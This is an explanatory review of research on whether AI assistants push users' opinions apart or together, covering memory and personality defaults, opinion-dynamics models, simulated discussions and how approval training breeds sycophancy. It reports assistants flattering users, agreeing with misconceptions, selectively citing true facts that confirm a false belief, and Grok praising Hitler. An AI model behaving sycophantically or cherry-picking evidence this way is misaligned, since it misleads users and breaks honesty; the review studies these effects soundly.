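# Do AI Assistants Push People's Views Apart or Together? Sycophancy, Personalization and Shared Defaults

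## How an assistant could divide a public or make it more alike

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and write text in conversation. Each runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of writing how to continue a text. People ask assistants about taxes, vaccines and elections as well as homework and recipes, and researchers disagree about how this affects public opinion. Some expect assistants to agree with each user and so harden existing divisions. Others expect them to give everyone much the same answer and so bring people's views closer together, perhaps too close.

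Suppose a city is considering a congestion charge on cars, and two residents use the same assistant. One runs a delivery firm and says the charge looks like a tax on people who have to drive for a living. The other cycles to work and says they are sick of the traffic. Both then ask whether the city should introduce the charge.

An assistant that mirrored its users would emphasize to the firm's owner what the charge costs small businesses, and conclude that the city should drop it. It would emphasize cleaner air and faster buses to the cyclist, and conclude that the city should go ahead. Every factual statement in both answers could be true. An assistant with a shared default would give both residents the same answer. It might say that such charges usually reduce traffic, that the effect on poorer drivers depends on how the city spends the money, and that the plan is on balance worth trying.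 A real assistant can do some of both, giving both residents the same verdict but using a warmer tone with the one who already agrees with it.

Mirroring means giving users with different views different answers, each closer to that user's own view. It is usually a sign of sycophancy, the wider tendency of an assistant to agree with users, flatter them or favour their side more than the evidence warrants. So an assistant that confirms a correct belief is not sycophantic, and neither is one that tells the owner about exemptions for vans and the cyclist about new bike lanes.

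The shared default is the stance, framing and style of an assistant's answers when nothing about the user changes them. It need not be neutral. The centre is the position toward which the assistant's answers pull its users. In the example, the centre is on the cyclist's side, and it could be far from the midpoint of the city residents' views.

Personalization means changing answers based on stored or inferred information about the user, such as a memory of past chats. A persona is a character, tone or viewpoint that a user or company selects for the assistant. Approval training teaches a model to produce answers that people rate highly or choose over others. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes the usual version, in which people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, developers fit a second model to those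 choices, and developers then use that model's scores to train the assistant. Approval training could divide a public, because people may reward answers that agree with them, but it could also make their views more alike, because a single set of scores shapes the answers everyone gets.

### Convergence, divergence and a shift of the average

On a scale from 0 to 100, the owner's support for the congestion charge starts at 30 and the cyclist's at 70. The table gives five possible results of their conversations.

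| What happens | Owner | Cyclist | Distance | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the conversations | 30 | 70 | 40 | 50 |
| Mirroring moves each 10 points outward | 20 | 80 | 60 | 50 |
| Both move halfway to a centre at 50 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 50 |
| Both move halfway to a centre at 80 | 55 | 75 | 20 | 65 |
| Both move up 10 points | 40 | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Only the cyclist moves, up 10 points | 30 | 80 | 50 | 55 |

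Divergence is a rise in the distance between people who began on opposite sides, and convergence is a fall in it. A shift of the average is movement of the whole population in one direction, and it can happen with divergence, convergence or neither. If two opponents each move halfway toward the same point, the distance between them halves wherever that point lies, but their new average depends on where it is. So a finding that opponents drew closer doesn't show whether they met in the middle or both ended up on one side. Nor can we tell from the average alone whether they drew closer.

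A shared default could push people's views apart, as in the last line of the table. Both residents could read the same favourable answer, and the owner could distrust it while the cyclist could be encouraged by it.

The distance between the two sides also doesn't show what happens within each side. If four residents start at 20, 40, 60 and 80, and the first two move to 30 while the other two move to 70, the average opponent and the average supporter are still 40 points apart. But the two residents on each side now hold the same view, so beliefs have homogenized within each side.

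The scale measures an attitude, and an assistant may affect factual beliefs, moral and political views, votes and writing differently. Whether a charge cut traffic in some other city is a factual matter, so evidence can settle who has moved closer to the truth. Whether it is fair to make drivers pay is a moral and political question, on which two well-informed residents may always disagree. In a yes-or-no referendum, a resident who goes from 45 to 55 probably changes sides, while one who goes from 70 to 90 votes as before. If both residents ask the assistant to draft a letter to the council, the letters may demand opposite things in the same structure and phrasing. Their writing would have become more alike while their beliefs had not changed. A finding about one of these outcomes is weak evidence about the others without further argument.

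### Features that change an assistant's answers

How much the assistant's answers to the two residents differ depends partly on what information it has about them. In the example, each resident revealed a view in the question, but an assistant with memory can draw on views expressed earlier. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page current in late October 2026, ChatGPT can use past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Since April 2025, a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming has also compiled memories from chat history without the user asking. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a stronger version began to reach paying subscribers in the United States in June 2026, with free users to follow. So if an owner complained about the charge in the spring, the model can use that complaint in the autumn without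 the owner repeating it.

Most users probably never change these settings, so the defaults matter.

- **ChatGPT.** OpenAI's help page explains the controls without stating the default. BGR, a technology news site, reported in 2025 that saved memories and the use of chat history were both on by default outside Europe. That fits the April 2025 update to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), which contains a provision for users who have "already opted out".
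- **Claude.** Memory is on by default for individual users, free and paid, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, from August 2026. It leaves out politics, religious beliefs and other sensitive subjects unless the user chooses to include them. On company plans memory starts switched off, as Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* specifies.
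- **Gemini.** In April 2026 Google extended memory of past chats to Britain, on by default, in Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. The company's stated aim was an assistant that is not "a generic tool that works the same for everyone". Connecting Gmail, Photos, YouTube or search history is a separate step that the user has to opt into, according to Google's help page from March 2026. Declining that step leaves the memory of past chats on, as Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence* points out.

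Anthropic's exclusion of politics from Claude's memory is most relevant to mirroring, but it can't remove every clue to a user's politics. Claude still remembers the user's job and the people and places in their life, which often hint at how they vote.

Custom instructions differ from memory because the user writes them. They are standing guidance on what the assistant should know and how it should respond, and they can push either way. One user may ask for answers from a conservative standpoint, while another may ask the assistant to argue back. ChatGPT also has selectable personalities. OpenAI's list from September 2026 has a default that the company calls "clear and neutral" and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. Since December 2025 users have also been able to turn warmth and enthusiasm up or down, as Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm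 and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025) reported. OpenAI says the personalities change the model's style, not its capabilities or safety rules. But style is hard to separate from substance here. OpenAI promises "reflecting your thoughts back" with Friendly and "clear callouts of risks, gaps, and trade-offs" with Candid, so the owner of the delivery firm would probably meet a different amount of challenge from each.

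A company that offers an assistant can give it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's own words. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent’s personality*, a guide for developers, recommends using these instructions to set tone, level of detail and style across all conversations. They can also influence the views an assistant expresses. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, instructed its assistant Grok not to avoid politically incorrect statements and to treat opinions found in the media as biased. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI reversed many of the changes, as The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* (2026) recounts. Such a change alters the shared default for every user at once, which no individual's settings can do.

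Over the past year the companies have mostly moved toward more personalization. When OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, more personal answers were one of the selling points, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). One exception is ChatGPT's temporary chats, which stay out of the user's history. Since late August they have ignored memory and custom instructions unless the user asks for them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Even within ChatGPT, the default is not quite the same for everyone. From October 2026 paying users and free users got different versions of GPT-6 in ordinary chats, according to the same notes.

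### Where the two positions come from

The worry about echo chambers comes from research on social media. In 2001 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned that online services could fragment a society by connecting like-minded people and leaving them less exposed to everyone else. *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers* (Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues, 2024) extends the worry to chatbots. It argues that because talking to a language model resembles talking to a person, a model that echoes its users could feed polarization and radicalization. On this account, an echo chamber doesn't require a group of like-minded people, because the assistant itself agrees with the user.

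To test whether chatbots echo users' opinions, Nehring and colleagues took 333 opinions from Twitter posts about climate change, feminism, atheism and legal abortion, and gave each one to five chatbots without further instructions. Annotators marked every reply as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. On average, the chatbots agreed 3.02 times as often as they disagreed. The ratio was highest for an early version of Meta's Llama (6.22) and lowest for ChatGPT (1.63), which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time and often declined to take a side on atheism and abortion. The researchers attribute the agreement to the models' training text, in which a sentence is much more likely to agree with the one before it than to contradict it.

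This is thin evidence about today's assistants because all five models are long out of date, the annotators agreed with one another only moderately, and nobody measured how the replies affected readers. A more lasting finding is that the chatbots agreed more readily with statements in favour of these causes than with statements against them. So the models followed their users and also leaned one way, and the same small dataset showed both effects at issue. Nehring and colleagues also noted that research on social media had become more qualified since Sunstein, finding that platforms can widen as well as narrow what people see and that echo chambers mostly affect the fringes. The same qualifications should probably apply to concerns about assistants that are borrowed from that research.

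The opposite view, that assistants make a public more alike, drew attention in early 2026, mostly through essays. The philosopher Dan Williams called language models a "technocratising" force, a term that Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces to his essay of 3 March. Williams argues that social media shifted influence from experts to ordinary people and that language models will partly reverse the shift. John Burn-Murdoch made a similar argument in a *Financial Times* analysis later that month. The essay in The Argument makes the case at more length. A handful of companies build the leading models, using overlapping training data and researchers who move between the same few employers. That data draws heavily on newspapers, encyclopedias and academic journals, and later training pushes answers toward mainstream expert opinion. On this view, the models' errors lean toward the consensus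 and away from the fringe.

One objection is that people can ask the same model for the best case for any position. The Argument concedes this but answers that varied output is compatible with central control, as it was with the printing press, which spread quarrels while also standardizing English. That seems right about who produces the answers, but it doesn't settle what the two residents end up believing, because they see only the output.

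Shared defaults and personalization each raise both hopes and fears. Those who worry about echo chambers fear that the public will no longer share enough facts to argue with itself. Those who expect moderation hope assistants will supply those shared facts, but the essay in The Argument also warns that a shared reality need not be a true one, and that much depends on who controls it. Gârbacea argues that models trained on averaged preferences serve an "average user" who matches nobody and spread the norms of educated Western English speakers. In this account, personalization would protect variety, but it could also create filter bubbles and lock people into their present values. OpenAI has argued for personalization with a similar reservation. When the company announced new personalities in November 2025, its executive Fidji Simo, in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, welcomed "millions of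 different ways ChatGPT shows up in the world" but thought personalization would be unhelpful if it "only reinforces your worldview".

Neither convergence nor divergence is good in itself. If the assistant gives both residents the same wrong forecast of how much traffic the charge will remove, they may come to agree but be worse informed. If it correctly tells the owner that the plan has no exemption for vans and the cyclist that the city's worst air is along the cycle route, they may end up further apart but with better reasons for their views.

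## What formal models predict

A formal model represents the two residents as numbers and the assistant as a rule, then works out the rule's consequences. This shows which assumptions produce convergence and which produce divergence, and therefore what an experiment would need to measure, but not how real people respond to an assistant.

### One centre, two centres and amplification

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, describe the pull of an AI system with a short formula:

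f(x) = m x + (1 − m) v

Here x is a view between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour), v is the centre, and m is the weight that the original view keeps. If m is 0.8, a view moves a fifth of the way to the centre. A view already at the centre does not move. The model describes writing tools, so x is the view in a person's draft and f(x) is the view that readers see after the AI has edited it. The formula can also stand for a user's own view before and after a conversation, but that is a bigger assumption because people can ignore what an assistant tells them.

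Tsirtsis and colleagues restrict m to values between 0 and 1, so their AI always pulls views toward v. An m above 1 would push views away from v, which is a simple way to represent an assistant that exaggerates whatever its user already thinks. This extension is not theirs. After enough repetitions it pushes views past the ends of the scale, so anyone using it has to cap them at 0 and 1.

This example has four users, with views of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The first two form one camp, with an average of 0.3, and the other two form another, with an average of 0.7. The table applies the formula once under each of four assumptions.

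| Assistant | The four users | Gap between camp averages | Gap within each camp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| One centre at 0.5, m = 0.5 | 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Centres at 0.3 and 0.7, m = 0.5 | 0.25, 0.35, 0.65, 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Centres at 0.1 and 0.9, m = 0.5 | 0.15, 0.25, 0.75, 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Amplification about 0.5, m = 1.5 | 0.05, 0.35, 0.65, 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

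With a single centre, the gap between the camps shrinks by the factor m, wherever the centre lies. If each camp has its own centre at its own average, the gap stays at 0.4 and each camp becomes more uniform.

As long as m is below 1, the gap moves toward the distance between the two centres. The new gap is m times the old gap plus (1 − m) times the distance between the centres. So personalized answers widen the gap only if they are further apart than the camps already are. For example, personalized answers centred at 0.4 and 0.6 would reduce the gap from 0.4 to 0.3. This matters when interpreting audits, because an assistant that gives the two sides different answers could still be bringing them together.

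Centres at 0.1 and 0.9 widen the gap to 0.6, the same as amplification does, but they make each camp more uniform. Amplification instead spreads out each camp's members, because it moves the people with the strongest views furthest.

### How social influence enlarges a small bias

People also influence one another, and an edit to one person's post reaches everyone who reads it. To include this, Tsirtsis and colleagues build on the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard model of social influence from 1990. In each round, a person's new view is a weighted average of their starting view, with weight k, and the views they hear from others, with weight 1 − k, so k represents the person's stubbornness. Tsirtsis and colleagues add an AI that edits the views people hear, which has the same effect as adding a person whose view never changes and who has a small influence on everyone.

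Suppose the average view is 0.5, the AI's centre is at 0.8, m is 0.8 and everyone's stubbornness is 0.3. The first round of editing moves the average post from 0.5 to 0.56, a bias of 0.06. Readers combine what they see with their starting views, which takes the average view to 0.542. They then write new posts from there, the AI edits those as well, and the next average is 0.566. The process settles at about 0.595. The total shift is 0.095, or about 1.6 times the bias of a single round of editing. Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that this factor is

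(1 − k) / (k + (1 − k)(1 − m))

which here is 0.7 / 0.44. The proof assumes that everyone is equally stubborn, that the AI edits everybody's posts, and that each person has as much influence on others as others have on them. Friends who influence each other equally would fit, but a celebrity with a million followers would not. The factor is above 1 only if m(1 − k) is greater than k. With a stubbornness of 0.6 in the same example it would be about 0.6, so a sufficiently stubborn public dampens the bias.

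The proof is about the average, but one can solve the same equations for two camps that start at 0.3 and 0.7. If each camp listens only to its own members, the edits reduce the gap from 0.4 to 0.27. If everyone listens equally to everyone, the gap ends at 0.12 with or without the AI, and the edits only shift the average. In this model, a shared centre brings people together most when the camps don't talk to each other.

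Tsirtsis and colleagues measured the bias in practice by asking nine language models to improve real tweets, or to turn arguments into posts, on 13 contested topics. They instructed the models to keep the user's voice and meaning. Classifiers trained to recognize a text's stance then scored each text from 0 to 1 before and after. All nine models introduced biases, mostly in similar directions. The 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 moved tweets toward support on every topic except atheism. Those topics included both Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, so part of the effect is probably a tendency toward upbeat wording rather than a political leaning.

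Some rewrites changed sides. When Gemma improved tweets against feminism, the classifiers scored 61% of the results as favourable, but they scored fewer than 1% of its rewrites of favourable tweets as against. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the only proprietary model in the test, reversed fewer tweets, with corresponding figures of 19% and 1%. On the death penalty, by contrast, gpt-5.6-luna turned 11% of arguments in favour into posts against, and about 2% of arguments against into posts in favour. Some of these reversals happened because the model missed sarcasm. For example, a model from the French company Mistral rewrote a tweet that mocked alarm about melting ice, with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax, as a sincere warning.

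The researchers left such reversals out of their main estimates because they thought users were unlikely to post something they disagree with, but the biases remained. One weakness is that classifiers, not people, rated the texts, and they were right about 87% of the time on the original tweets. If they misclassify cheerful prose as support, the measured bias would be too large. However, the scores did change as expected with the instructions. After the researchers told Gemma that it strongly supported conservative views, its bias in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed. A persona can therefore move the centre, as can a platform's own instructions, which the researchers also tested with Grok. If liberals and conservatives each chose their own persona, public opinion would gather around two centres instead of one.

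To see how the measured biases could affect opinion across a network, the researchers simulated about 81,000 Twitter accounts with their real follower connections. In the simulation, Gemma edited the posts of 60% of the users. On abortion, the average opinion always shifted in the direction of Gemma's bias, by up to 8.9 times the bias of a single round of editing. The shift was largest when opinion was almost evenly split and Gemma favoured the smaller side.

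The figure of 8.9 is a maximum across many settings and is easy to overinterpret. In the formula, the factor cannot exceed (1 − k)/k, so it could reach 8.9 only if k were about 0.1 or lower. The simulated network doesn't meet the formula's conditions, so this is a rough guide, but it suggests that the largest effects occur when people give about nine tenths of the weight to what they read and hardly any to what they thought before. The simulation also assumes that users who adopt the tool let it edit everything and accept every edit. LinkedIn offered a tool of this kind for more than two years but has since discontinued it.

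A shared centre can also be mistaken. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that learns from people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. Nobody in the model is stubborn, so everyone ends up with the same belief, and the paper examines how far that belief is from the best estimate their combined information would support. If the AI retrains quickly, it mostly learns from beliefs it has already shaped, and no way of weighting its training data reliably makes the public better informed across different kinds of society. Several local AIs, each trained on people who know about a particular topic, do reliably help, and replacing them with a single global one makes the public worse informed on at least one topic. The model's assumptions rule out lasting division, so it can't explain it, but it does give a reason to want more than one centre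 even if a single one would produce agreement. The same feedback loop between users and training underlies the lock-in hypothesis, which holds that models and their users reinforce each other's beliefs over time.

### How a rational user can spiral into a false belief

The formula so far assumes amplification without explaining it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows how amplification could arise from a conversation, even if the user reasons perfectly. News reports of people who became dangerously sure of strange ideas after long exchanges with chatbots prompted the work.

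Imagine a user who has no idea whether a vaccine is safe. In fact it is. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, with a probability equal to their current confidence in it. At 50%, they are as likely to call the vaccine dangerous as safe.
2. The chatbot finds two facts that bear on the question. Because the vaccine is safe, each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing to safety and a 2/5 chance of pointing to danger.
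3. The chatbot reports one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random and tells the truth. A sycophantic chatbot makes whichever claim best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, whether or not it is true.
4. The user revises their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each supporting claim multiplies the odds by 1.5 (3/5 divided by 2/5), so two in a row take the user from 50% to 69%. The user is then more likely to voice the same opinion again, and a sycophantic chatbot will support it again. Once one side has 12 more supporting claims than the other, the user is over 99% sure that side is right.

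Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 such conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure that the falsehood was true. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened significantly more often even when only a tenth of the replies were sycophantic. When all the replies were sycophantic, half the users became convinced of the falsehood. The rest became sure of the truth, but for no better reason, since the replies gave them no information about the world. A chatbot that made random false claims, regardless of the user's opinion, also misled some users, but fewer at every level. In the model, then, much of the damage comes from the feedback loop between the user's opinion and the chatbot's replies.

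All these users began undecided but ended up on opposite sides, depending largely on what they happened to say early on. Yet with a fully sycophantic chatbot, the average belief would stay near 50%.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove more generally that average confidence in a claim can stay the same while individuals become certain, if a chatbot generates its evidence as though the user's stated opinion were true. With the odds from the vaccine example, a user who is 60% sure rises to 69% with probability 0.52 and falls to 50% with probability 0.48. The probability-weighted average is still 60%. Across a population, people get no closer to the truth on average, but each person who keeps receiving evidence for the same opinion grows more confident in it.

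Stopping a chatbot from making things up only partly solves the problem. Chandra and colleagues tested a chatbot that reports only true facts but picks the one that suits the user. Suppose the user believes the vaccine is dangerous. With two facts available, the chance that at least one points to danger is 64%, so the sycophantic chatbot can confirm the false belief in 64% of its replies. An impartial chatbot would do so in 40%. Most of the sycophantic chatbot's replies therefore point to danger, although most of the facts do not. Users spiralled less often than with a chatbot that invents facts, but still significantly more often than with an impartial one, even when only a tenth of the replies were sycophantic. Emphasizing small businesses to the delivery firm's owner and cleaner air to the cyclist was the same kind of selection.

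Another remedy is to warn users that the chatbot may be sycophantic. In a further version of the model, the user has this warning, knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its claims, and estimates from the conversation how often the chatbot is sycophantic. This greatly reduced spiralling. Users noticed when the chatbot was very sycophantic, discounted what it said and remained undecided. The risk was greatest at intermediate levels of sycophancy, where the chatbot is informative often enough to be worth listening to. When between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, warned users still spiralled significantly more often than they would have with an impartial chatbot.

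The researchers then combined the two remedies. Warned users of a truthful but selective chatbot fared better than unwarned ones, but the risk was still above the baseline once a fifth of the replies were sycophantic. The truthful chatbot misled warned users more than the one that invents facts did. The researchers attribute this to a biased selection of true facts being harder to detect than fabrications.

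Chandra and colleagues treat the perfect reasoner as the best case, so if even this user is vulnerable, we shouldn't be surprised if ordinary people are too. I think this is only partly right about reasoning and less clearly right about exposure.

A perfect reasoner takes every claim from an apparently impartial source at full value, but many people barely change their minds after talking to a chatbot, which would protect them from a spiral. The simulated user also has no friends, newspapers or doctor to consult during the 100 rounds. Outside evidence would slow the spiral, and in this example it would usually point to the truth. In another model of rational users, from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), users discount the flattery they expect and their views converge, though they converge less if they underestimate it.

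### Personalization in simulated discussions

The vaccine model has one user and one chatbot, whose only information about the user is the opinion just voiced. Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, add groups and personal profiles. They ran 50,000 simulated group discussions of 50 controversial statements, such as whether parents should have the right to genetically modify their unborn children. Language models played both the people and the assistant. Each simulated person had a profile with traits such as religion, education and politics. They rated the statement on a five-point scale, heard from another person and in most settings from an assistant, and then rated it again, for seven rounds.

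The researchers told the assistant to agree, to disagree or to stay neutral. They also varied whether it received no information about the person, the person's profile, or the person's latest answer. They compared the average final rating for each statement with the average from discussions without an assistant.

In mixed groups, an assistant that disagreed with no information about the person changed the average rating by 0.123 points. When it had the person's profile, the change was 0.211 points. The profile also strengthened the effect of an agreeing assistant, but it made no significant difference for a neutral one. Knowing only the person's latest answer had little effect, and for a disagreeing assistant it reduced the change to 0.098 points. So personalization mattered when the assistant also agreed or disagreed with the user. Even the largest of these changes was about a fifth of a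 point on a five-point scale.

As Grisold and Schneider acknowledge, these numbers measure the size of a change but not its direction, so they don't show whether opponents moved together or apart. Averages can also hide change. If an agreeing assistant makes supporters more favourable and opponents more hostile, the two movements cancel out and the average shows almost no change. The proof by Batista and Griffiths gives reason to expect this pattern. The study found that disagreement had larger effects than agreement, which the researchers suggest is because people at the end of the scale have no room to become more extreme. Cancellation could also be part of the explanation.

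A neutral assistant changed ratings by 0.069 in mixed groups and by 0.123 in groups of similar people. The researchers think similar people push one another toward stronger views, and the neutral assistant interrupts this. The equations for two camps work differently but gave a similar result. A shared centre reduced the gap between the camps most when each camp listened only to its own members. Neither result comes from real groups.

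### What simulated people cannot show

Tsirtsis and colleagues and Chandra and colleagues simulate people with equations, so the assumptions are explicit. When a language model simulates the people instead, it is hard to separate the result from the assumptions built into the model.

Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, ran the same debate about subsidies for electric cars with six models. Ten simulated people discussed the issue for 20 rounds. Their opinions, on a scale from −1 to 1, began with a standard deviation of 0.47. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated all ten people, the standard deviation fell to 0.08, close to consensus. With Claude Sonnet 5, a later model from the same company, it fell only to 0.36. The researchers also repeated the opinion surveys without any discussion. The standard deviation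 then rose to 0.60 with GPT-4.1 and fell to 0.14 with Claude Opus 5.

Much of this movement seems to be toward the model's own opinion. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, fitted equations much like the Friedkin–Johnsen model to discussions among 30 simulated people about climate change, vaccines and gun control. The view the researchers assigned to each person never received a weight above 0.04, while a fixed opinion that depended on the model and the topic received between 0.17 and 0.37. The researchers caution that this fixed opinion may partly reflect the prompts and their scoring of the posts. But *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the final consensus hardly depended on where the participants began. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics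 Using AI Agents* (2025), simulated users drifted toward neutral views whichever model, network or recommendation system the researchers used.

When one model simulates every member of the public, they all share its defaults before an assistant is added, and any convergence may come from those defaults. Grisold and Schneider reduce this problem by comparing each discussion with one that has no assistant and by using three models. Even so, the models' results correlated only modestly (0.30 to 0.38) on which statements would produce the largest changes.

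Simulated people are also a poor test of whether an assistant can create new division. In experiments by Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues, no group that began neutral split. Lasting camps appeared only when the researchers had assigned the simulated people opposing views or group identities. The equations of Chandra and colleagues predict that undecided users of a sycophantic chatbot will split. Only experiments with undecided real people can test that prediction.

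## How training on user approval produces both agreement and sameness

The formal models take an assistant's sycophancy, or its centre, as given. Approval training can produce either one by the same arithmetic, depending on why raters prefer one answer to another.

### From comparisons to a trained assistant

Developers start with a base model, which has only learned to continue text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers that people or other models wrote. Approval training usually comes next. Developers fit a second model, called a reward model, to people's choices between answers. The reward model gives every answer a score, and the difference between two scores should predict how often people choose one answer over the other. If 60% choose answer A over answer B, A should score higher by the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, about 0.41. Training then makes the assistant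 more likely to give high-scoring answers, while a penalty limits how far it moves from the way it answered before approval training.

Some developers use direct preference optimization instead, which skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant on the comparisons themselves.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed an idealized version of training against a reward model. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the technical name for this kind of training.) With only two possible answers, their result reduces to this:

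new odds of A = old odds of A × e^(b × score difference)

Here b is the strength of the training. Suppose the model begins by giving answer A half the time. If b is 1, it ends up giving A 60% of the time, which matches the raters. If b is 4, it gives A 84% of the time, so training has amplified a slight preference among raters. The result also depends on how often the model gave A before training. With b at 4, a model that started at 1% would rise to about 5%.

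Suppose 60% of raters choose whichever answer about the congestion charge sides with the person asking. With b at 4, the assistant tells the firm's owner that the charge is a mistake 84% of the time, and tells the cyclist that it is a good idea 84% of the time. Now suppose instead that each rater chooses the answer they agree with, and 60% of them support the charge. The assistant then backs the charge 84% of the time for both residents. The first case produces mirroring, and the second produces a shared default. A single reward model can learn either pattern because it scores each answer together with its prompt.

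Shapira and colleagues conjecture that approval training produces more sycophancy when people rate answers to their own prompts, because the rater's view is then the user's view. Independent raters would weaken that link. But if those raters lean one way, the assistant could mirror users somewhat less and favour the raters' views instead.

### What raters reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides the standard evidence that raters reward agreement. The researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and estimated how each feature changed the chance that people preferred an answer. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no feature changed the chance by more than about six percentage points, and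 people also preferred truthful answers.

The same researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an assistant from 2023. It scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the error usually scored higher than the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time. This was a severe test, since the researchers had picked each false answer as the most convincing of 4,096 attempts. Training against the reward model made Claude 2 more likely to praise work the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when the researchers used the reward model to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers became less sycophantic on two of three measures.

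Shapira and colleagues help explain the mixed results. They took questions on which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on 30 to 40% of the questions. Selecting high-scoring replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. Approval training can therefore reduce sycophancy where raters reward a correction.

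Neither study distinguishes well between justified and unjustified agreement with a user's claim, at least in the data from human raters. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study. They used a language model to grade how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim was valid. On a test set of 299 answers, the model matched the majority of three human graders 92% of the time. The table shows, in percentage points, the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

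| Dataset | Raters | All comparisons | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. If we leave them out, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets, close to the 60% in the example above, and 52% of the time in the third. Much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple story that raters teach models to flatter. They add that a model could still learn that agreement in general is rewarded, even if raters had good reasons for rewarding it.

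Chatbot Arena's figure of 23.4 for invalid moral claims fits the conjecture about people rating answers to their own prompts, since that is what its users do. The support is weak, because the datasets also differ in topics, instructions and models, and the overall preference for agreement was larger in HH-RLHF. The researchers also only analysed the choices and did not train a model on them.

### Agreement from other sources

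*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models become much more sycophantic during approval training, as they should if that training is the main cause of sycophancy. It used three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each training stage. Across three tests of sycophancy, approval training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after approval training.

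One of the tests resembles the situation of the two residents. A user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions on politics, philosophy or language research the model supports. The base models sided with the user about 72% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. SmolLM3 reached 92% before approval training, which did not raise it further. Tülu 3 went from 72% to 85% in supervised fine-tuning and then to 92% in approval training. OLMo 3 rose to 80% and then 82% in the same two stages, and reached 94% only in a final stage that rewards answers a computer can check.

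These results suggest that human raters aren't the only cause, but they don't rule out approval training as a cause. Many of the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning came from larger commercial models that had themselves been through approval training. The habit could have spread through these answers, but Yang and colleagues couldn't trace it.

Studies disagree partly because they treat different behaviours as one. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt included a claim about the answer, every base model already moved toward it, and moved further if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But when a user objected to an answer without giving a reason or an alternative, base models mostly kept it, and every version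 with further training gave way more often. If the same holds for opinions, an assistant that agreed with the owner's opening complaint about the charge would be showing a tendency learned from the original training text, which is where Nehring and colleagues located it. An assistant that gave way to the owner's later "are you sure?" would be showing a tendency that developers added.

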